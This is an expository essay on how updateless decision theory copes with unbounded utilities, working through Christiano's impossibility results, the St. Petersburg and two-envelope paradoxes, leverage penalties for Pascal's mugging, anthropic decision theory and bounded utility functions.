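An agent with unbounded values might rank her policies by something other than expected utility. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, showed that this is harder than it looks. His arguments concern only which lotteries an agent prefers, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and they use no utility function or infinite sums. Each of an updateless agent's policies is a lottery, because it gives her some probability of each possible history.

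Christiano's first result is that the following conditions are inconsistent:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline outcome and an endless series of better ones. She always prefers an even chance of the next outcome in the series, with the baseline otherwise, to the certainty of the one she has.
- **Dominance.** If she prefers each lottery in one series to the corresponding lottery in another, she prefers any mixture of the first series to the same mixture of the second. This holds even if both series are infinite.

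Suppose a lottery's prizes are happy years of life. After the draw, the organiser lets the agent exchange her prize for a 50% chance of the next larger prize.

| Prize drawn | Probability | Exchange on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Even chance of 1 year |
| 1 year | 1/4 | Even chance of 3 years |
| 3 years | 1/8 | Even chance of 9 years |
| 9 years | 1/16 | Even chance of 27 years |
| … | … | … |

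If she values each additional year equally, she prefers the exchange in every row. By Dominance, she prefers the lottery with exchanges to the lottery without them. But both lotteries give her nothing half of the time, one year a quarter of the time, three years an eighth of the time, and so on. They are the same lottery, so she prefers a lottery to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

The second result needs outcomes that are unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good, but it uses a weaker form of Dominance. Under this form, a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every lottery in it is better than that outcome, and worse if every lottery in it is worse. One example is a lottery that gains 1 with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, gains 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth,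 and so on, every pair is worse than getting nothing. If we instead set the first gain aside and pair the second outcome with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first gain and every pair are better than getting nothing. The same lottery is therefore both worse and better than getting nothing.

Christiano later added a third result for readers willing to drop Dominance. It assumes that if the agent is indifferent between an outcome and each lottery in a mixture, she is indifferent between that outcome and the mixture. If the gains and losses are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities as before, each pair balances, so the lottery is worth nothing. But if she sets the first gain aside, the remaining payoffs also form pairs that balance, leaving only that gain, so the lottery is worth more than nothing. The result also assumes transitivity and that a mixture of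 two lotteries ranks between them.

At least one of these assumptions must be given up. Christiano considered unbounded utilities the easiest to give up, but acknowledged that this is a claim about what people value, which they may not feel free to change. An agent could instead reject Dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. She would then see no improvement in receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or in doubling the probability of every good world. If she ignored small probabilities, she would have to reject Dominance even for finite mixtures. For someone determined to keep unbounded utilities, Christiano preferred the more drastic step of no longer defining preferences over probability distributions and finding another way to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance, though he still thought it would be jarring.

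Commenters proposed allowing unbounded utilities but excluding problematic lotteries. An agent could accept any finite mixture of well-behaved lotteries but refuse to consider some infinite mixtures. One commenter thought this was reasonable as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. Christiano replied that, under his own beliefs, the expected number of happy people in the universe already seemed to diverge.

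The same commenter explained why a broad prior makes such lotteries hard to exclude. A short program can toss a simulated coin until it lands tails and then search for an outcome whose utility is at least 2^n, where n is the number of tosses. Each value of n contributes at least 2^−n × 2^n = 1, so the program has infinite expected utility. If the agent gives it any positive weight, the sum that defines her expected utility diverges.

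Christiano also considered limiting each decision to finitely many outcomes. He objected that if a person might face infinitely many different decisions in her life, her parents' choices about how to raise her have infinitely many possible outcomes. This objection is especially strong for UDT, because an updateless agent makes all her decisions at once.

### Two envelopes and no predictor

In the lottery with exchanges, an agent who has seen her prize always wants to exchange it, although a policy of always exchanging gives her the same chance of each prize as a policy of never exchanging. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) describes a similar conflict. For each of two envelopes, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and puts in 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The agent receives envelope A and may switch to envelope B. Let each dollar be worth one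 unit of utility to her.

Each envelope holds $2^n with probability 2^−n, so each possible n adds $1 to its expected contents, which are therefore infinite. Suppose someone who maximizes expected value opens envelope A and finds $1,024. Envelope B has only one chance in 1,024 of holding more, but its expected value is still infinite, so she switches. She would do the same whatever she found in A. It seems to follow that she should switch without looking, yet before she looks she has the same information about both envelopes.

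Nobody predicts her choice, and her decision doesn't affect what is in either envelope. The case therefore meets both assumptions under which UDT and conditioning agree. The proof of that agreement fails because it rearranges a sum into one group of terms for each observation, which is valid only if the sum converges. Here the expected gain from switching has infinitely large positive and negative parts. Every group is positive if the terms are grouped by the amount in A, but negative if they are grouped by the amount in B.

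Chalmers concluded that an agent who would prefer B to A whatever she learned cannot always infer that B is better. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, likewise lists invalid decision rules among the reasons such arguments fail.

If the game has a limit, the agent's best choice after looking once again matches the best policy before she looks. Suppose an envelope stays empty if the coin has not landed heads after 40 tosses. Its expected value is then $40, so both before and after looking, the best policy is to switch if she finds $32 or less and keep A if she finds $64 or more.

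In the unlimited game, choosing a policy only partly protects her. If switching costs $1, an updateful agent pays to switch whatever it observes. Always switching gives her the same chances as never switching, minus a dollar, so she has a clear reason to keep A. But both policies have infinite expected value, so UDT's formula does not rank one above the other, and she needs a further rule to compare them.

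Agents can lose money by reasoning in the way Chalmers rejected. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a lottery ticket, A, whose value in dollars will be a power of two and whose expected value is infinite. Before the draw, the organisers offer to replace it for one cent with ticket B, which will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, unless A is worth $1, in which case B is certain to be worth $2. The exchange looks favourable whatever A is worth. If A is worth $8, B is worth an average of $9.14. The owner accepts. The organisers then offer, for another cent, a third ticket that is related to B just as B is related to A. He accepts again and receives ticket A, so he has paid two cents for the ticket he already had.

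### When no policy is best

UDT can also fail when every policy has a finite expected utility. In a case Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much of the apple as possible.

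Suppose that staying in the Garden is worth 10, the whole apple is worth 1, and each piece is half the size of the one before, starting with half the apple. Taking the first ten pieces is worth about 10.999, and taking every piece is worth 1. Whichever finite set she chooses, she could get slightly closer to 11 by adding another piece, but she can never reach it, so no choice is best. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does about the others. The same is true of every other piece, but if she follows this advice for each one, she takes them all and loses the Garden.

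Arntzenius and colleagues reply that when Eve must choose all her pieces at once, rationality does not require her to take each piece just because taking it is better than leaving it, whatever else she takes. That inference is safe with finitely many policies, since one of them must be best, but with infinitely many there may be no policy with the highest expected utility.

The damage is small in Eve's case, because she can aim to get within 0.001 of 11. But suppose a mugger doubles his promise each time the agent turns him down, and she always assigns the same small probability to his being honest. Accepting any offer is then better than accepting the one before it, but never accepting is worth nothing. Her expected payoff has no upper limit that she could aim to get close to. Arntzenius and colleagues think that in such cases an agent can only rank the available choices, unless she sets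 an arbitrary standard for what is good enough.

This kind of failure can occur even when utility is bounded, as Eve's case shows. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example in which an agent should eventually take an action but always does better to wait one more step. To ensure that an optimal policy exists, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that waiting forever cannot be worth much less than waiting a very long time.

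If Eve decides about one piece at a time, it matters whether she can bind herself. Binding herself to take the first million pieces keeps her in the Garden, but that plan isn't the best, since taking one more piece would be better. If she can't bind herself and believes that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, she has reason to take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that this reasoning is correct and leads to her expulsion.

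Her commitment must also be extremely robust. In a footnote, they credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece is fatal. If these chances are independent, she is practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

An updateless Eve doesn't need to bind herself separately, but she still has to choose a policy. A rule such as "take the first n pieces, where n is the smallest number that brings me within 0.001 of the limit" would work, but it goes beyond the instruction to maximise. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines binding and other possible solutions to cases in which each choice in a series is an improvement, but the limit is much worse than one would expect from those improvements.

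### Comparing policies world by world

One way to rank policies with infinite or undefined totals is to subtract before adding. In *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two acts by their difference in each possible state of the world. In UDT's terms, let p(w) be the prior weight of world w, and let u(w, f) be the utility of policy f there. The relative expectation of f over g is

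R(f, g) = Σ_w p(w) × [u(w, f) − u(w, g)].

If this sum has the same total whatever order its terms are added in, the agent prefers f when the total is positive and g when it is negative.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2^(n−1) for n tosses. Colyvan's Petrograd game uses the same tosses but always pays one unit more. Both games have infinite expected utility, but their payoffs differ by 1 in every state, so the expectation of the Petrograd game relative to the first game is 1. Relative expectations can also be used to compare games whose expected utilities are undefined. For example, adding one unit to every outcome of the Pasadena game makes it better by exactly 1.

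The method also removes the worlds in de Blanc's second proof. Those worlds ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same amount under every policy and cancel when she subtracts one policy's payoffs from another's. In counterfactual mugging, paying would still have its usual advantage of $4,950, even if the prior also included any number of unrelated worlds with enormous payoffs.

Meacham objects that relative expectation requires each state to have the same probability under both acts. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist cannot use the contents of the opaque box as states, because their probabilities depend on her choice. An updateless agent can avoid this difficulty by using world-programs as states. Her policy affects what happens when a program runs, including what the predictor puts in the box, but not the program's prior weight.

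But the sum of differences can diverge too. Comparing the Pasadena game with doing nothing leaves all the original terms in place, so their order still matters. Comparing paying Pascal's mugger with refusing him runs into a similar problem. One environment might play its valuable recording only if the agent pays, and another only if she refuses. Under de Blanc's conditions, there are enough environments of each kind that the positive differences sum to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so R has no value.

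Even perfect symmetry would not make paying and refusing tie, because the total depends on how the terms are grouped. Suppose that for every world that rewards payers, another of exactly equal weight rewards refusers by the same amount, as in Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger. With payoffs of 3^k and weights proportional to 2^−k, the weighted differences between paying and refusing are proportional to 1.5, −1.5, 2.25, −2.25, 3.375 and so on. Pairing each gain with the equal loss gives a total of zero. Leaving the first gain unpaired and pairing each loss with the next gain gives 1.5 + 0.75 + 1.125 + …, which is infinite.

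The method also fails if two games depend on different coins. Matching their outcomes state by state then pairs each result of one coin with every result of the other, and the differences may no longer converge. Meacham instead ignores which state produces which outcome. He orders the outcomes of each act from worst to best, gives each outcome a width equal to its probability, and measures the area between the two resulting curves. In the two-envelope case, switching and keeping produce identical curves, so they are equally good, and a $1 fee for switching makes keeping better by exactly 1.

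This comparison also gives an answer in some versions of Pascal's mugging. If the rewards for paying and refusing are exactly symmetrical, the two lines differ only by the $5 the mugger asks for, and the agent should keep her money. But if the payoffs are 3^k and each reward for paying is even slightly more probable than the matching reward for refusing, the area in favour of paying is infinite, so she should pay any finite sum he asks for.

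## Making large impacts improbable in the prior

An agent could avoid infinite totals if her prior made enormous payoffs improbable enough. In an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a prior. Others had proposed giving a low probability to worlds in which very many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that the fate of so many people has little to do with what any random person claims to control. A world with 3↑↑↑↑3 potential victims might then be fairly likely, but a stranger in an alley, or the person he is talking to, would hardly ever decide what happens to them.

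### Counting the people who decide

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned Hanson's suggestion into a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten decisions can settle any one person's fate, and that at most ten people can share responsibility for each decision. A world of X people then contains at most 100X pairings between a person and somebody who settled that person's fate. Anyone who settles the fate of all X people accounts for X of these pairings, so at most 100 people can do this. A random person has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. Replacing the arbitrary limit of ten would change only the 100, so the penalty for affecting N people would still be roughly 1/N.

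Under the penalty, people can still come to believe that they are important. Yudkowsky supposed that the galaxies within reach could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the about 100 billion humans who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. If hardly anyone else in the universe has experiences like hers, a look around the room can convince her that she lives on Earth. To believe that she has great leverage, she needs experiences that are at least as rare as the leverage is large. No experience is rare enough to support leverage over 3↑↑↑3 people, because far more people would hallucinate the scene than live through it.

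*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If global warming affects trillions of future people, the chance that anyone alive today can do something about it starts at around one in trillions. But overcoming trillion-to-one odds takes only 40 bits of evidence, so this starting point does little harm. The work also points out that in an infinite universe everybody could affect X people, and then the counting argument sets no limit. Yudkowsky had restricted the argument to finite networks of causes and suspected that infinity was the problem.

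The argument is also limited to decisions that settle somebody's fate. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a mugger who runs simulations of human history one after another. He offers a few people in each simulation the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. A speck of dust settles nobody's fate, so perhaps one person in a billion could receive such an offer. The total harm from refusing would still be enormous.

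### Adding a complexity penalty

A leverage penalty is not enough by itself. If the probability of saving N people is exactly 1/N, every such offer has an expected value of one life, which is well worth $5. Yudkowsky imagined an agent who haggles with the mugger and ends up paying a penny to save N/500 people. Her probability for that is 500/N, so the penny also buys one expected life. The sum over all possible offers diverges too, because offers to save N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on each add one expected life.

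Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. Suppose that for each k there is one offer that takes k bits to describe and would save N_k people. Its prior probability is 2^−k × 1/N_k, so it contributes 2^−k lives to the expected total. These contributions add up to one life, however fast N_k grows.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a different argument for making the probability fall in exact proportion to the reward. If it fell more slowly, the mugger could always win by naming a larger number. If it fell faster, an agent might refuse to pay $20 for a large reward but accept the same deal split into 2,000 requests for a penny each. The argument assumes a proportional penalty would treat the two cases alike, but Yudkowsky's haggling agent shows it doesn't. Each penny buys as much expected benefit as the $20 would have, so the agent may accept all 2,000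 small requests after refusing the large one.

### When evidence matters and N does not

With both penalties in place, an offer to save N people has a prior probability of s/N of being genuine, where s is the complexity penalty. If the agent sees evidence that is L times as likely when the offer is genuine as when it is false, this probability rises to about Ls/N, as long as that is still small. Multiplying by N gives an expected gain of about Ls lives. This doesn't depend on N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to provide better evidence instead.

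Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 2^−50, or about 9 × 10^−16, and that charities can save a life for $100,000. The $5 the mugger wants would save 0.00005 lives if given to charity. If he performs a miracle with an L of a billion, paying him saves only about a millionth of a life in expectation, and the agent should refuse. If L is a trillion, paying him saves about 0.0009 lives in expectation, and she should pay. She would decide the same way whether he offered to save 3↑↑↑3 people or 3↑↑↑4.

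### The Muggle objection

A penalty of 1/N can be so severe that no evidence the agent could realistically get will make it believe the offer. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an agent he called a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for $5, and she refuses because she gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex. He then opens a fiery gap in the sky, and people on the next street scream, but she still refuses. She would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe him, and it is far more likely that her neurons rearranged themselves by chance and made her hallucinate the scene.

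A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. They imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. The people alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, so they would have enormous leverage if the equations were true. The Muggle rejects the equations, even though they fit petabytes of data.

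The calculation with L makes her behaviour more sensible, but not her beliefs. If the gap in the sky has an L of a billion, the expected gain from paying is a billion times what it was before, so she may hand over $5 while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky thought this was less stupid than ignoring the sky, but found the reasoning suspiciously clever. He was uneasy about an agent who pays while putting her chance of doing any good at around 10^9 in 3↑↑↑3.

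Yudkowsky preferred to let the agent revise the prior itself. He compared this to a mathematician who gives an unproved theorem a probability of 50%, then learns of a lemma that makes the theorem almost obvious and raises her probability to 91%. The theorem followed from her axioms all along, so she has corrected a mistake about what her assumptions implied. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. By Bayes' theorem, she should raise the probability to 10^−90. Yudkowsky would have her ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10^−100 was a sensible prior.

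The mugger answers that if the agent admits a gap in the sky would persuade her, she must already give his story a much higher probability than 1/3↑↑↑3, so she should pay now. Yudkowsky replied that the mugger has to open the sky, not just ask her to imagine it. He conceded that this position is logically incoherent but defended it as reasonable for a mind that cannot work out everything its assumptions imply. Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe an open-minded agent who also replaces her prior, but does so because a new possibility has occurred to her.

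A commenter asked why an agent would not commit in advance to treating any such miracle as a hallucination. Before the sky opens, she assigns a meaningful probability to hallucinating and an infinitesimal one to meeting a real Matrix Lord, so she expects that revising her prior would be a mistake. An updateless agent would follow the policy that is best according to her original prior.

Whether that policy ignores the miracle depends on the product Ls. If L is a billion and s is 10^−6, responding to the miracle is worth 1,000 expected lives even by the original prior, so she has no reason to ignore it. If s is 10^−15, responding is worth only a millionth of a life, or 10 cents at $100,000 per life. By the original prior, she should then keep her $5 even while the sky burns, but a later self with a revised prior would pay. She has a reason to allow the revision only if she already suspects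 that her prior contains an error that a miracle would expose, and in that case the prior she uses to choose her policy leaves out that suspicion.

### What the penalty could mean without a probability of being someone

Hanson's argument relies on the probability of being one particular observer among many. UDT assigns weights to whole worlds, so an updateless agent never considers how unlikely it was that she would be the one standing in the alley. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post argued that it is therefore a mistake to base the leverage penalty on who one is likely to be, and described two other sources for the same factor of 1/N.

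| Reading of the penalty | What shrinks as N grows | Where it could enter UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic probability | The chance of being the person who decides | Nowhere |
| Share of reality | How real each being is | The weights on worlds and their parts |
| Weaker concern | How much the agent cares about each being | The utility function |

"Anthropic" here means reasoning from one's own existence as an observer. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, showed how an agent can make decisions in such cases without anthropic probabilities. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, the experiment ends there. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She never knows what day it is when she wakes.

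Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Under the self-sampling assumption, she keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats herself as a random observer within it, so the answer is 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats herself as a random member of the set of all possible observers. Only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads, so the answer is 1/3.

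Hanson's penalty depends on which of these assumptions we use. Under the self-indication assumption, a world with N observers becomes N times as likely, which cancels the 1/N chance of being the one who decides. Armstrong notes the same cancellation for a philosopher who has no counterparts in either of two possible universes. The anthropic reading therefore needs something like the self-sampling assumption, and a decision about which beings count as observers.

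Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x and adds up the gains from all her awakenings, her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she instead averages the gains over her awakenings in each world, her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, so she should buy only below 50p. These price limits correspond to probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 for heads, but both calculations use a probability of 1/2, and the limits differ because of how she values her other awakenings.

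Anthropic decision theory extends this method to agents who are not identical. Each agent looks for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. The agent adopts this linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT.

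Armstrong applied his theory to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher puzzle. The universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and the two are equally likely on physical grounds. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption bets on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. Under Armstrong's theory, a selfish philosopher accepts only even odds, because he wins just one bet however many counterparts win theirs. A philosopher who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his counterparts in the larger universe win the same bet.

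Armstrong considers the second bet no more counterintuitive than maximising expected utility with large utilities and very small probabilities. But that same procedure leads Pascal to give the mugger his money, so the comparison offers little reassurance about Pascal's mugging. An agent who adds up everybody's welfare gives the mugger's world its ordinary weight and counts all N lives in it, with no factor of 1/N to offset their number.

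### Shares of reality and weaker concern

The factor of 1/N can return if each being in a larger world counts for less. To show that his two penalties were compatible, Yudkowsky described a multiverse in which both would hold. It contains every universe that a program can generate, and each universe gets an amount of reality that halves with each extra bit in its program. In a universe with N causal nodes, the elements of its network of causes and effects, each node gets 1/N of that amount. Saving everyone in the mugger's universe can then matter no more than that universe's share of reality, so the expected total converges.

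Yudkowsky called the substance in this model "magical reality fluid" so that he would not mistake it for an explanation. One critic answered that such a multiverse was untestable and was therefore useless for deciding how an AI should treat tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted only to show that the two penalties do not contradict each other, not to assert that the multiverse exists. Another commenter regarded the whole proposal as a patch over two theories that do not work together.

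The model also requires a way to divide reality when a universe is infinite. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* describes an infinite universe that is the same everywhere, so no point is easier to specify than another. No finite amount of information can then pick out a point, and there may be no natural way to give its parts shares that add up to a finite total.

An agent can get the same arithmetic without making any claim about reality if she cares less about each individual when there are more of them. An average utilitarian, for instance, values the average welfare of everyone who exists. Suppose she gives the mugger's world a weight of 10^−20. Saving everyone in it raises the average there by at most one life per person, so her expected gain is at most 10^−20, whatever N is. In an ordinary world of 10 billion people, wasting $5 loses 0.00005 lives, or 5 ×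 10^−15 lives per person. She refuses every offer because this loss is larger than the most she could expect to gain.

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* reached a similar position by considering duplicates. A human brain has about 10^10 neurons, and the number of states it can be in is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3. Most of the people the mugger offers to save would therefore be copies of one another, and the commenter was not sure that copies matter as much as distinct people.

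Averaging has odd results elsewhere, as Armstrong shows with a version of the Doomsday argument. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving a crisis, and 1,000 times as many people will live in total if it does. An average utilitarian can choose between two coupons that pay somebody £1, one if humanity survives and the other if a fair coin lands heads. She values the coin coupon about 500 times as highly, because £1 adds much less to the average in a large population. She gives survival and heads the same probability, but her choice makes her look as if she expects doom. Her utility function is compatible with UDT, but only people who share her values have a reason to use it.

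### Counting the deceived

Part of Hanson's idea still applies in UDT, even to an agent who counts every life in full. Most people who encounter a mugger's story are hearing it from a liar or imagining it, and an updateless agent's policy affects everyone who reasons as she does. If she pays, the others pay too, so she has to include their losses when she evaluates the policy.

Suppose her prior gives weight p to a large world in which one mugger is genuine and will save N beings if his listener pays. Another dN listeners in that world hear the same story from frauds and cannot tell the difference. The remaining weight, 1 − p, goes to a small world with one listener and one fraud. Paying costs each listener c dollars, and each dollar would otherwise have saved v lives.

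In the large world, a policy of paying saves N lives and loses cv × dN lives, ignoring the payment to the genuine mugger. In the small world it loses cv. Compared with refusing, paying therefore gains

pN(1 − cvd) − (1 − p)cv.

When N is very large, the second term hardly matters and the sign depends on d alone. With c = 5 and v = 10^−5, the results in the large world are as follows.

| Deceived listeners per being saved, d | Lives lost per being saved, cvd | Net lives gained per being saved | Better policy for large N |
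|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | Pay |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Pay |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 5 | −4 | Refuse |

Refusing wins only if d is above 20,000, but d cannot be more than 1 if the deceived listeners are among the N beings and each hears the story once. Yudkowsky's remark that nearly everyone who expects to save 3↑↑↑3 people is hallucinating does not do much to show that d is large enough. If one person in a million has such a hallucination, almost all of those who believe the story are wrong, but d is only about 10^−6. With p = 10^−20 and this d, paying becomes the better policy once N passes about 5 × 10^15.

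An agent who used the self-sampling assumption would reach the same threshold for d. If she knew that she was a listener in the large world, her chance of having met the genuine mugger would be about 1/(dN). Paying him would save 1/d lives in expectation and cost cv, so she would refuse if d were above 20,000. For the updateless agent, the losses of the deceived listeners have the same effect as the leverage penalty. But she also multiplies the result by the number of listeners, so the largest worlds in her prior still dominate her decision, and her expected utilities can still diverge.

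Asking for a miracle helps here too, because it lowers the effective value of d. Suppose d is 1,000,000, so that paying on the mugger's word alone loses 49 lives for every being it saves. If genuine muggers always open the sky, and only one deceived listener in a billion sees it open, then paying only after that miracle lowers the effective value of d to 0.001.

### Beneficiaries who never decide anything

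Hanson's counting argument assumes that the beneficiaries could have been in the agent's position. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post imagined a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs do not receive offers from muggers, so a person who receives one is not unusual among beings who do. Adding pigs increases N without adding deceived listeners, so d falls towards zero. A machine that values paperclips would be even more vulnerable to such threats, since paperclips neither decide nor experience anything.

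Yudkowsky tried to cover such cases by counting causal nodes instead of people. Some physical process has to produce each moment of a pig's life, so a world with that many pigs has at least that many nodes. The agent's node is in a very unusual position among them. The same reasoning would apply to a mugger who threatens one person with 3↑↑↑3 years of suffering, because each year needs its own nodes.

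A commenter replied with a universe in which artificial machines of unlimited power simulate vast numbers of happy animals, or of people who always see a label telling them that they are in a simulation. Somebody who sees no label knows that she is not one of them. If she counts the simulated beings as observers she might have been, seeing no label is strong evidence against the large universe, and the penalty remains. If she does not, the penalty disappears, because the large universe keeps its full probability and she may have enormous influence in it. More broadly, the commenter argued that anyone relying on the penalty would need near-infinite certainty in it. Even with only a one-in-a-million chance that a rule without the penalty is right, an offer to save N beings in a world of weight p would be worth about 10^−6 × pN, which again grows without limit. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded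 like a problem.

The share-of-reality reading handles pigs better because it reduces the value of every being in a large world, whether or not that being makes decisions. But an agent who is unsure whether reality divides in this way faces the same difficulty, because even a small probability that it does not makes the expected value depend on N again.

### Influence over larger universes

Enormous stakes can arise even when nobody makes an offer. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) asked whether people's decisions might control universes far larger than this one. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposed, many richer universes probably contain simulations of ours. People might escape a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might release them out of altruism or a wish for company. Events in a larger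 universe might also depend on human decisions even if nobody there simulates people step by step, because superintelligent beings there could work out what people here would do.

Dai suggested that a superintelligence descended from humanity might use some of this universe's resources to look for such universes and work out how best to influence them. UDT already counts this kind of influence, and because all the simulations of a person act together, the agent doesn't need to guess which one she is. How much the larger universes matter depends on how she values what is in them. If she adds up lives, a universe with room for 3↑↑↑3 of them outweighs this one even if she gives it very little weight. If each life counts for less in a larger population, the larger universe may matter no more than this one.

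Dai was not sure whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging. A solution to the mugging might show that trying to leave a simulation is a mistake for similar reasons, but he did not think the analogy was close enough to make that highly likely. He also denied that he was recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger. He wanted civilisation to get into a position to work out the right answer, and he hoped that advanced AI would be competent enough at philosophy to help. Studying the question takes few resources, but searching for larger universes would use resources that could have supported lives in this one, and a large enough imagined universe could justify using all of them.

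## Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

A leverage penalty changes the agent's prior. She can instead keep her prior and change how she values policies, either by bounding her utility or by ignoring outcomes that are too improbable.

### A limit on each world or on the total

If utility always lies between −B and B, so does the expected utility of every policy. The sum that defines it converges in any order, and de Blanc's theorems no longer apply. There may still be no best policy, as in the case of Eve's apple.

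A UDT agent can bound utility in two ways, because Dai's utility function ranks whole vectors of histories. She can bound each world's value and then take the weighted sum, or she can take the weighted sum of unbounded values and then bound the total.

Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin to decide between two worlds, each with 80 happy lives. On tails, it asks the agent to give up all 80. On heads, it raises the 80 to 1,000, but only if the agent would have given up all 80 on tails. Let the limit be 100 in both versions, so anything above 100 adds no utility.

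| Policy | Lives after heads | Lives after tails | Utility with a limit on each world | Utility with a limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000 | 0 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 | 100 (down from 500) |
| Refuse | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An agent refuses to pay if her utility function bounds the value of each world separately, but pays if it bounds the total across worlds. UDT permits either utility function, so the choice depends on what she values.

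Whether the limit applies to each world or to the total also matters when she meets Pascal's mugger. Suppose the limit is 100, each ordinary world holds 80 lives' worth of value, paying him lowers that value by 0.001, and the world where he is genuine has a weight of 10^−20. With a limit on each world, paying can raise the value of his world by at most 20, which adds 2 × 10^−19 to her expected utility. This is far less than the loss from paying, so she refuses however many lives he promises. With a limit on the total, a promise of 10^22 lives adds 10^−20 × 10^22 = 100 before the limit applies. Her utility rises from 80 to 100, so she pays.

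A limit on the total does protect her if her doubts about the mugger are mathematical. Dai's formula takes the probabilities for such doubts from the function M and multiplies them by utility after applying the limit. A 10^−20 chance of gaining 20 units of utility is then negligible.

Limiting the total can also leave her indifferent between all her policies. If her prior includes a world of weight 10^−20 that holds 10^22 happy lives under every policy, the total has already reached 100. A smooth curve that approaches the limit without reaching it would preserve differences between finite totals. But de Blanc's worlds can make the total infinite under every policy, and then all her policies tie.

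*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* recommends bounded utility because refusing threats doesn't protect an agent from someone who simply wants to mug her. The post notes that even if she cares less about each additional person, a mugger can get around this by offering utility directly. If the utility of each world is capped, he can't offer more than the maximum. The maximum must still be low enough. If she assigns a probability of 10^−20 to his delivering the payoff, she is safe only if the most she could gain is less than 10^20 times the utility she would lose by paying. Protection from threats also requires a limit on how low utility can go.

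### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any way of avoiding the mugger has an unwelcome consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. Every exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and she dies that night.

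Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such prospects has at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any guaranteed finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, some larger finite payoff is worth giving up the guarantee for.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity.** For some prospects, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

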